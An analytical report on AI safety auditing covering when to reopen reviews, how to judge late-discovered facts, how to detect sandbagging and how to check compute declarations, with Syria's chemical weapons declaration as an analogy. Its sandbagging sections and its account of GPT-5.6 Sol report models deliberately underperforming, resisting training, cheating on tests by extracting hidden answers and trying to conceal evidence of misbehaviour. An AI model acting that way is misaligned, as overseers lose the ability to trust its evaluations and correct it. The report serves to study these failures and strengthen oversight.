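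No court or agency appears to have settled whether the Illinois phrase creates any duty to revisit reports, and the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. Legislators had noticed that the audit provisions were vague. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Senate Republican Leader John Curran complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the audits and what they should include, but TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

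Without waiting for a court, a developer and its auditor could sign a contract that names the standards they are using, lets the auditor keep secure working papers, and sets out what happens if a report proves wrong. The developer would also have to agree to publish a revised report, since the Act's 30-day publication rule was plainly written for the annual report.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

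The clearest test of corrected disclosures used on their own comes from arms control. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Members must declare all their chemical weapons and the facilities that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then checks the declaration and verifies that the weapons are destroyed.

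In its first declaration, Syria reported about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of them out of the country in June 2014, and contractors finished destroying the declared stockpile by January 2016. Inspectors could not have organised the removal and destruction without being told what existed and where to find it.

Inspectors found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration almost immediately. In 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to question Syrian officials about the declaration, and Syria began to amend it. That July Syria added a plant for making ricin, a highly toxic protein, and by October it had added three research facilities. These corrections gave inspectors more places to visit and brought the ricin plant into the destruction programme.

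But each correction came with claims that inspectors had to take partly on trust. Syria maintained that it had disposed of all its ricin before joining the Convention. Inspectors could visit the plant to see what equipment was there, but they could not measure ricin that Syria said was already gone. The new entries also did not prove that the list was now complete.

Samples soon suggested that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had not declared any nerve agent work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) considered Syrian officials' explanations insufficient. In April 2017, more than a year after the declared stockpile was destroyed, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government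 responsible.

Later work raised doubts even about facilities that Syria had declared. One plant had been on the list for years, and Syria had said it was never used to produce or weaponise nerve agents. In 2020, the OPCW reported evidence that it had been, and asked Syria for the types and quantities of agents involved.

The questioning also depended on Syria's cooperation. From 2021, Syria held up further consultations by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert. By late 2024, the team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven. The OPCW warned that the other 19 might involve large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions. More than ten years after Syria submitted the declaration, the OPCW still could not confirm that it was accurate and complete.

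After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW said in 2025 that it wanted to examine more than 100 locations beyond those Syria had declared. The number gives some idea of how much the amendments had left unsettled, though suspicion about a location does not prove that anyone made weapons there.

Syria is an extreme comparison, because its government was fighting a civil war and had strong reasons to hide its weapons. There is no comparable evidence about any AI developer, and a company also has employees who can leave and talk, and regulators who can fine it. Syria's amendments were worth having because they gave inspectors new sites and new questions, but they could not show that nothing was missing. An honest company can have the same problem if its staff have not found everything.

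The OPCW's finding that it had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile also remained correct, but people took it to mean more than it did. In July 2014, US Secretary of State John Kerry claimed that the agreement had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons, when inspectors had confirmed only the removal of those Syria had declared. An AI auditor who confirms a corrected disclosure needs to be equally careful not to imply that the developer has nothing else to declare.

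### Why a corrected statement needs its own check

Anthropic's July 2026 statement on its cyber tests shows that an honest disclosure can be wrong. The statement was prompt and detailed, but readers could not tell that the search behind it had missed a fourth incident.

A developer usually corrects its record with the same staff, logs and software that produced the mistake. If the logs are incomplete, the correction may be too. The developer also chooses how widely to search, and it has some incentive to admit only what outsiders already know. A candid admission can then make readers less likely to suspect that anything is missing.

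California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said nobody can expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", CBS News reported. The same objection applies to corrected disclosures, because a developer that admits a fault still decides how serious it was. Anthropic, for example, judged that the missing filters were very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

Checking a corrected disclosure can take much less work than a new audit. The developer would state what it had claimed, what it now believes, when it found out, which records it searched and what remains uncertain. The auditor would confirm the dates, test a sample of the records and look for places the search had missed. The auditor might also rerun one test if the correction concerns a capability. If it concerns compute, the auditor would check whether the new total explains the hardware use that exposed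 the error, since a developer could otherwise declare just enough extra training to avoid further questions.

Verifying a correction does not have to delay the first announcement. A developer could publish the correction at once, marked as unverified, and the auditor would add its conclusion later. If the developer refused to let anyone check the correction, the auditor could warn users itself, where its contract or the law allowed.

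Publishing a full correction would sometimes be dangerous. A detailed account of how someone got biological weapons advice from a model might help other people do the same. Illinois and New York already let developers redact published documents for public safety if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A developer could publicly disclose that a safeguard had failed and that an earlier claim no longer held, and describe the method only to the auditor and the regulator.

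The OPCW's running count of open issues is also worth copying. An auditor could publish how many questions each correction raised, how many it resolved, and which unresolved questions might affect the audit's finding. Readers could then see whether repeated corrections were resolving the matter or only raising more questions.

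## When a late-discovered fact is material

Supporters of reopening, deferral and corrected disclosure disagree partly about which late-discovered facts are important enough to need a response. Auditors would constantly reopen reviews if the threshold were low, and would leave nearly everything for the next review if it were high. A developer may also owe a correction that no auditor needs to act on. Facebook owed one after it misled the European Commission about a point that turned out not to affect the Commission's merger decision.

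AI auditing has no accepted test for whether a late-discovered fact is material. The three tests below come from financial auditing, METR's reviews of Anthropic and the licensing of nuclear reactors. None of them was written for facts that emerge after an AI review, so applying them here is an extrapolation.

### The two-part test in AS 2905

Under PCAOB's AS 2905, an auditor that has confirmed a late-discovered fact must act on it if two things are true:

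1. The fact would have affected the auditor's report if the auditor had known about it at the time and the company had left it out of the accounts.
2. The auditor believes that people who are relying on the accounts, or are likely to, would attach importance to the fact.

The first part is easier to meet than it may look, because the auditor has to assume that the company never dealt with the problem. For an AI review, the question would be what METR would have written if it had known about a fault that Anthropic still left out of its risk report. METR would probably have objected to the omission, even if it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

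A financial auditor's report centres on one opinion about the accounts, and most facts are too small to change it. METR's Opus 4.6 review rates 15 separate claims, so a late-discovered fact is more likely to change some part of it. An AI auditor that borrowed financial auditing's materiality test would need to say whether a fact is material only if it affects the overall conclusion, or also if it affects just one of the supporting claims.

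The second part spares readers corrections that none of them would care about. But the auditor has to guess what matters to people it may never have met. An insurer might care a great deal about a gap in a developer's training records that a customer using the model to write emails would ignore.

The auditor decides both parts of the test, and the standard has no procedure for outsiders to challenge its decision. This makes the test quick, and the auditor can start investigating before anyone has proved a case. The main danger is bias, since the auditor has an incentive to decide that it would have written the same report anyway.

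### METR's severity grades

METR gave each of its objections to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report one of three grades:

- **Minor:** very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant:** creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but does not affect the key conclusion.
- **Critical:** likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR's review of the revised report contains six significant issues and no critical ones.

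Anthropic could answer METR's objections with private evidence, and METR sometimes changed how serious it considered an issue as a result. For example, Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments for any that might reward seeking power. METR first considered the information about this scan a significant issue. Anthropic then told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, but that staff had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR reduced the issue to minor. The failed scans would have looked worse if METR had learned of them without knowing about the staff check.

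These grades distinguish a flaw in the argument from a flaw that changes the conclusion, a distinction AS 2905 does not make clearly. But an auditor that reopened reviews only for critical issues would rarely reopen one. Anthropic's case rested on four main claims, including that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals during testing. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain" and still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. A new fact could therefore badly weaken one of the four main claims without counting as critical.

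Grading each issue separately can also hide their combined effect. Several significant issues might together give good reason to doubt a conclusion that none of them would overturn alone. METR partly avoids this by also rating the conclusion as a whole. An auditor who adds a late-discovered fact to the list would have to reconsider that rating too.

### Reopening a nuclear licensing record

Members of the public can challenge a proposed nuclear licence at a hearing before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Once the hearing record has closed, anyone who wants to add evidence has to file a motion to reopen it. According to eCFR's *Motions to reopen*, the federal government's online text of the rule as of July 2026, the motion must meet three conditions:

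1. It is timely, although the presiding officer may consider an "exceptionally grave issue" that someone raises late.
2. It addresses a significant safety or environmental issue.
3. It demonstrates that the evidence would be likely to produce a materially different result, or would have done so if the officer had considered it originally.

The person filing the motion must prove all this with sworn statements from experts or people who know the facts, and must explain separately how the motion meets each condition. If the allegations come from a confidential informant, the filer must identify the informant to the presiding officer and ask for an order protecting the informant's identity.

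This makes it hard to delay a power plant with speculation, but it also shuts out true warnings from people who cannot yet prove them. The exception for grave issues doesn't help these people, because it excuses only lateness. A licensed plant may also be running while the argument continues. ELR's *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986) summarises a case in which a federal appeals court let the NRC authorise full-power operation of a plant while two motions to reopen were pending. The summary gives no reason to think the plant was unsafe, but if either motion had been right, it would have been running with the problem unresolved.

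In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed applying this test more widely. Under its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), new objections filed after a standard closing date would also have to meet the reopening standard, so that only critical issues could enter late. The NRC wants to finish most hearings within 8 to 14 months, partly because a presidential order requires it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) listed November 23, 2026, as the planned date for the final rule.

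The NRC's reason for the change is speed, but a fact discovered in the fifteenth month can matter as much to safety as one discovered in the fifth. AI auditors face similar pressure from release schedules. If they raise their materiality threshold to meet a deadline, they should tell readers that the deadline is the reason.

### What a faulty experiment implies about the others

All three tests work best when a fact bears directly on one conclusion. A late-discovered fact can also change how much the auditor trusts everything else the developer reported.

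METR faced this problem while reviewing Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* included results from SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden side tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time when it worked without written reasoning. Anthropic found the improvement over earlier models concerning, but judged that it did not undermine the report's conclusions.

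When Anthropic privately admitted that the experiments were faulty and had probably overstated the model's ability, METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more wary of the report's other results.

An invented example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose an auditor thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with faults in 2% of its experiments, or careless, with faults in 20%. The auditor checks one experiment at random and finds a fault. That result is ten times as likely if the developer is careless, so the auditor should now be about 91% confident that it is. The expected fault rate in the unchecked experiments rises from 11% to about 18%.

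METR's own adjustment was small, and an auditor has good reasons to adjust less than the example suggests. A developer that finds a fault and discloses it voluntarily has shown that it catches some of its mistakes. A fault in one team's code may also reveal little about another team's work. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's processes after the chain-of-thought leaks, but did not treat the leaks as representative of Anthropic's safety work in general, because keeping the reasoning readable had not been one of the company's top priorities.

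Repeated faults should count for more. Redwood pointed out that graders had also seen the chain of thought of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this. With the two technical errors that affected Opus 4.6, that makes three separate failures of the same kind.

The NRC test leaves almost no room for evidence that only lowers trust in the other experiments, because lower trust doesn't show that the result would probably have been different. AS 2905 leaves more room, since an auditor could conclude that it would have asked for more evidence or written a more cautious report. METR recorded the SHADE-Arena faults under an issue it graded as minor, which seems right for a single fault. But small doubts can add up. Anthropic's August increase in its misalignment rating, for example, reflected greater uncertainty. An auditor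 that assesses each new fact separately and dismisses it as minor might never make such a change.

### Was the chain-of-thought leak material?

Whether the leak in Opus 4.6's training was material depends on how far Anthropic's safety argument relied on the model's reasoning being readable.

Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4.6 did not seem able to do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If the topic was missing from the text, the model would have to do that thinking inside single passes through its network, which limits how elaborate a plan can be. Anthropic did not claim that its models explain themselves honestly. It had little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete, and did not consider reading it a reliable way to catch harmful intentions.

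Anthropic gave two main reasons for believing this. First, the model did just as well on maths problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggested that the original wording contained no hidden code. Second, Anthropic wrote that it did not train its models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

The leak undermined the second reason. In its later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the sentence about training almost word for word, but now wrote that it did not "generally" train models this way.

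The leak undermines the paraphrase test less, because Anthropic ran the test on the finished model, after any effect of the leak had already occurred. But the test covered only maths. In Mythos Preview's training, the leak was confined to a few kinds of task, such as office work. If the same was true of Opus 4.6, a maths test would be a poor way to detect the leak's effects. METR had already doubted that the maths result would apply more broadly. It thought, for example, that a model might benefit more from hiding its reasoning when deciding whether to cheat than when solving an equation.

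Under AS 2905, the leak was probably material. If METR had known about it and Anthropic had left it out, METR would almost certainly have challenged the sentence about training, and might have agreed less strongly with the claim about hidden reasoning. The review was less than a month old when Anthropic disclosed the leak, and people were still using the model. METR had recommended more research into hidden reasoning, so at least some of its readers would have cared. The leak would be less clearly material if only a change to METR's overall conclusion counted.

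On METR's scale, the leak looks significant but not critical. It added uncertainty to two of Anthropic's four main claims, and METR had already found significant issues with both. But METR also based its overall agreement on other evidence, including several weeks of public use without a major incident.

The leak would fail the NRC test. An outsider could have filed promptly and argued that hidden reasoning is a significant safety issue, but would have needed unpublished figures from Anthropic to show that a different result was likely. The people who could have sworn to the details probably all worked at Anthropic.

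The tests disagree, which suggests using different thresholds for different responses. Anthropic's sentence about its training was wrong, which is enough to justify correcting it. The doubt about two main claims justifies asking METR to check them again. Withdrawing the whole finding would require stronger evidence that the leak had made Opus 4.6 more dangerous.

### Was an undeclared training run material?

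Suppose an auditor reported in April that a developer's most capable model posed very little catastrophic risk. In June, hardware records show that the developer had completed a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January and never told the auditor. In one version of this case, the resulting model was disappointing and the developer abandoned it. In the other, staff have used the model since February to write code and run experiments.

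| Test | Abandoned experiment | Model in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| AS 2905 | Material if the auditor had vouched for the developer's training records; probably not if it had assessed only one released model | Material, because the auditor would have tested the model or excluded it from the finding, and readers would care |
| METR's grades | Minor for the risk from the audited model, but possibly significant for trust in the developer's records | Probably critical if the hidden model is more capable than the audited one |
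| NRC test | Fails, because a different result is unlikely | Passes only if someone can prove what the run produced and how staff use it |

The amount of computing is the same in both versions, so auditors cannot use it to decide whether the run was material. It may still determine whether the developer broke a reporting law.

The auditor should also check what "abandoned" means, because a model that nobody uses any more can still influence its successors. Anthropic, for example, trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones. The auditor would need to know whether the developer kept the weights, whether anyone used the model before the project ended, and whether its output went into later training.

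An undisclosed model in internal use could make the original finding plainly false. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report focused on that model because it was the company's most capable and the one its staff used most. If a developer said the same of a model while its staff were using a stronger, undeclared one, the auditor would have assessed the wrong model. Evidence about the public model might not apply to the undeclared one, which would have no record of safe public use.

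The NRC's burden of proof works badly here. An outsider might have good evidence that the hardware was busy, but only the developer's staff would know what the hardware had produced. An employee who came forward would have to give evidence or reveal their identity to the presiding officer. A fairer rule would require the outsider to show only a credible discrepancy, and then require the developer to explain it. AS 2905 is closer to this approach, because the auditor has to investigate information that it would have looked into had it known of it during the original audit.

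### Could a number settle it?

A fixed threshold would leave auditors less room to excuse their own mistakes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification in AI, whereas financial auditors use materiality thresholds.

The closest later proposal is *Silent Updates* (2026), published in August, which would replace the phrase "material change" with three kinds of trigger:

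- **Capability:** the model's benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The developer must then evaluate the model fully again.
- **Drift:** the model's typical responses to a large set of prompts move beyond a set distance from what they were. The developer must document the change.
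- **Component:** the developer changes something around the model, such as its filters, tools, system prompt or computing budget for each answer. The developer must disclose the change.

*Silent Updates* describes its numerical thresholds as illustrative, so they do not supply the missing consensus. Its triggers also concern later changes rather than late-discovered facts, but an auditor could adapt the first and third. For the first, the auditor could compare a new test score with the score in its own report, instead of comparing two versions of the model. For the third, it could treat a difference between the declared system and the real one as a change, which would cover the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

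Even then, the triggers would probably miss both examples above. The chain-of-thought leak was in the training code, which is not part of the system that users reach, and nobody has shown that it changed Opus 4.6's behaviour. An undeclared run would not set off any trigger until the developer used the resulting model and someone knew to test it.

Other recent tests don't use numbers. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers rewrite their safety frameworks, counts a change as material if it affects who must act, what the rule covers, when it applies, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. Reordering sections or rewording a promise without changing its force does not count. By analogy, Anthropic's addition of "generally" to its sentence about training would count, because it narrowed what the sentence covered. This approach suits written claims,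 but it cannot measure how much a false claim affects the risk.

EU law uses a non-numerical test for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from the general-purpose models covered by the Code of Practice. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An ability that was present from the start but undiscovered would not fit this definition, because the system has not changed.

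Before the review begins, auditors could agree with the developer on which facts would be material. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this for Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacks the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain in the argument what observed behaviour would invalidate it, partly because the company is actively working to give its models many of the abilities that could undermine the argument.

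Near the start of its 2025 pilot review of Anthropic, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. An auditor could keep such a checklist and compare each late-discovered fact with it. The item "No grader can read the model's chain of thought" would have made the leak material whatever its effect on the overall conclusion. The item "The developer has told us about every model its staff use" would cover the hidden internal model, but not a failed run that nobody used.

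## Whether undisclosed capabilities and compute use can be confirmed

Reopening a review is useful only if the second examination can settle something the first one missed. An auditor who runs the same tests with the same access will usually get the same answer. Auditors can confirm fairly easily that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. Confirming that somebody hid the ability on purpose, or that a developer has declared every training run, is much harder.

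### Concealed, unelicited and added capabilities

Suppose an auditor reports in April that a model cannot break into a well-defended network. In June a tester watches the developer's current model do exactly that. There are three possible explanations:

- **Concealed:** the model could already do it in April, but the model or the developer deliberately held the ability back. This is sandbagging.
- **Unelicited:** the model could already do it, but the April tests failed to draw the ability out.
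- **Added:** the model gained the ability after April, from further training or a new tool.

The auditor can check whether an update added a capability by trying the newer method on the older model. If the old model succeeds, it already had the capability. If it fails, the update probably added the capability, although the new method may just suit the new model better. This test requires the developer to have kept the old model and the software around it.

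The auditor also needs to know that it is testing the same model as before. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to identify models by their answers alone. They put 500 selected questions to 16 models accessible only over the internet and compared the answers with ones collected earlier. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. An auditor could do the same if it had saved the answers from its first review. Matching answers show only that the model still behaves like the original, and the method might miss a model trained to imitate it.

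Some model updates add abilities that an earlier finding already allowed for. METR had concluded that small further improvements to models like OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked that conclusion by estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and METR kept its conclusion.

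A concealed capability is hard to tell from an unelicited one because both produce the same low score. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is underperformance relative to a model's real ability, which the tester may not know. If the developer is suspected of hiding the capability, dated records can settle the matter. For example, an earlier internal test with a much higher score than the one the auditor received would be strong evidence. If the model is suspected, its chain of thought might or might not mention failing on purpose.

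An auditor can correct a finding without first establishing whether anyone hid the capability, because a model that can break into networks is equally dangerous either way. Whether it was hidden matters more when the auditor decides how far to trust the developer's other results.

### How the test set-up changes the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test and published the paper, had used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test.

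With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. It produced the better result and cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The different reasoning settings behind the two top scores do not explain the gap between them. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% through OpenAI's adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

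OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a smaller effect in July from similar memory settings, which raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI sells access to these features, so it had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

Nobody had concealed anything in either case. An auditor who used only the Standard harness would have reported Astra's score accurately but underestimated what customers could do with the model. ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the features its developer built for it. A safety auditor usually needs results with those features too, since a malicious user could have them.

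Comparing scores from the two harnesses can also make an update look like a bigger improvement than it was. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model often cheated. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

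| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same test runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Repeating the runs would not settle which is right, because success is defined differently for each estimate. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

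METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores later proved wrong, METR could not rely on its own measurement instead. It would need new tasks that are harder to cheat on, or better access to OpenAI's evidence.

### An auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute

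Auditors rarely learn whether a suspicious model was sandbagging, so it is hard to know how often they are right. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building models whose true abilities they knew. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest but sometimes behaved oddly. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were deliberately underperforming. The tests covered coding, science questions, reasoning, a simple game and hacking exercises.

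The blue team had the models' weights, could see and change everything the models read, and could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be honest. This is much more access than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested through OpenAI's interface.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to look for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

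| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25%, missed | 96%, caught |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93%, caught | 49%, missed |
| Baobab | Honest | 92%, false alarm | 92%, false alarm |
| Maple | Honest | 91%, false alarm | 49%, cleared |
| Yew | Honest | 95%, false alarm | 95%, false alarm |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it even wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. It probably overstated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to get credit for catching a sandbagger. But a lower threshold for suspicion would not have solved the problem, because the team had also raised three false alarms.

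Training worked much better than reading or prompting. The blue team trained the model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, then measured how much its score rose. Cedar's score rose sharply. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. They thought the team would then have caught Oak.

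However, honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the weak comparison model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Oak's later gain was also much larger than the 13 points by which it had been underperforming. Training therefore gave the auditors a better idea of what a model could do, but the size of the improvement did not reliably show whether the model had been sandbagging.

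The blue team did better in an easier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to fool it. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

Ten models and one blue team across both games are too few to calculate a general detection rate from these results. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform. Such models may be harder to detect than one that reasons openly about failing a test, but a model with its own motive for hiding an ability might resist training better.

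If the first audit relied on prompts and transcripts, a reopened review should include some training of the model on correct examples, which requires deeper access. METR objected on similar grounds that the evidence in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report about the model's ability to hide its reasoning did not come from strong elicitation methods such as reinforcement learning or further training. Repeating Anthropic's tests would not have answered that objection.

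### Sandbagging experiments in 2026

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, also looked for sandbagging, but their auditor had much less access and could only send a model questions and read its answers. They used item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. A student who misses easy questions but answers hard ones correctly produces an unlikely pattern, and so may a model that deliberately changes some of its answers.

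The researchers calibrated their method on up to 192 models. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, either throughout a safety test or only on some of the questions. They set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would trigger a false alarm. At that threshold:

- The answer pattern alone caught 80 to 100% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions.
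- It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on every question, because consistent caution looks like an ordinary cautious model.
- Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier measurement caught 84% of those consistent runs.
- Using both checks caught 94 to 97% of runs of every type.

These rates are impressive for such an inexpensive test, but the models were hiding how readily they answer harmful requests, not a skill such as hacking. The second check also needs an accurate earlier measurement. An auditor who reopens a review has the results of the first one, but if the model was sandbagging then too, the comparison will show no change.

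A test that catches most sandbagging models can still produce mostly false alarms when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a test catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 108 models, only nine of which are sandbagging. A flag alone would then be a poor reason to withdraw a finding, though it would justify a closer look.

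Other signals have had less testing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama-3-8B, favoured a few answer positions when told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, choosing E or F more than half the time. This pattern is easy to check for, but other sandbagging models may not show it.

Probes might detect deception even when a model's answers don't look suspicious. In the auditing game, they correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result. The team had some reason for caution, since harmless habits also triggered the probes. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that probes worked less well on models trained to sandbag than on models only told to. A more recent overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions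 on attention-head functional networks* (2026) says that probe results vary between models and transfer poorly between types of deception.

Training by reinforcement learning can also fail, because a model that never tries the successful approach never earns a reward for it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) tested models built to resist reinforcement learning in this way on AI research and biosecurity tasks. Some resisted selectively and kept learning elsewhere. Fairly simple monitoring detected these models, as did adding random noise to their weights. Training on ordinary correct examples quickly recovered the suppressed abilities, which agrees with the auditing game. An auditor should therefore not rely on reinforcement learning alone.

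Better tools help only if the auditor uses them well. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and uses an AI agent to investigate them. Some tools could produce the right explanation, but the agent did not necessarily use it effectively. Similarly, the human blue team distrusted a probe that was accurate.

So far there is little evidence that deployed models sandbag without being told to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found no spontaneous cases. AISI also found none when it checked its own past test data, although some models had recognised that they were being tested. *Exploration Hacking* concluded in April that leading models had no natural tendency to resist training.

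That evidence mostly predates GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither observation proves that Sol sandbagged, but both make it riskier to assume that the next model will perform honestly in a test because earlier ones did.

### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting starts with everything a developer's chips could have done and subtracts everything the developer can show they did. The basic calculation is:

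work performed = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data, each other and repairs.

A developer with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform at most 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). Suppose the developer says that it used the chips for a single training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

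If the auditor assumes 40% utilisation, the chips performed 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.2 × 10²⁵ more than the developer declared. That excess would be enough to train a second model above the EU's notification threshold. But at 26% utilisation, the total is almost exactly what the developer declared. The gap alone therefore can't show whether there was a large hidden run or just one inefficient run.

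The auditor can explain the difference by checking records of how fast the declared run went. If the training logs show steady progress for 90 days at 26% utilisation, the low utilisation accounts for the difference. If they show 40% utilisation, the run would have finished in about 58 days, and the developer has to explain what 20,000 chips did for the other 32.

Several records would help with this:

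- the scheduler's log of which jobs ran on which chips and when
- the training run's own log of its speed, with the dates of its checkpoints (saved copies of the model)
- purchase records, leases and cloud bills that establish how many chips the developer had
- electricity readings for the same period

These records are most convincing together. A developer could leave a job out of one log, but it would be harder to make that log agree with a cloud company's bill and the electricity readings. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also has its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued that cloud companies probably had enough data to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and to measure how much compute each used. They generally could not tell which model a customer had trained without looking at confidential code or data.

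The auditor can also rerun part of the declared training. It starts from one checkpoint, trains with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. This helps establish that the declared run was real and needed roughly the compute the developer claimed.

### Repeated work, inference and failed runs

Even a perfect counter on every chip might not match an honest declaration. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP declared in the worked example would become 6 × 10²⁵, nearly all of what the auditor calculated at 40% utilisation. The developer and the auditor therefore need to agree on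 whether repeated calculations count.

Inference is harder to reconcile. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would have to process about 110 trillion tokens to account for the missing 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor could compare that number with the developer's traffic records.

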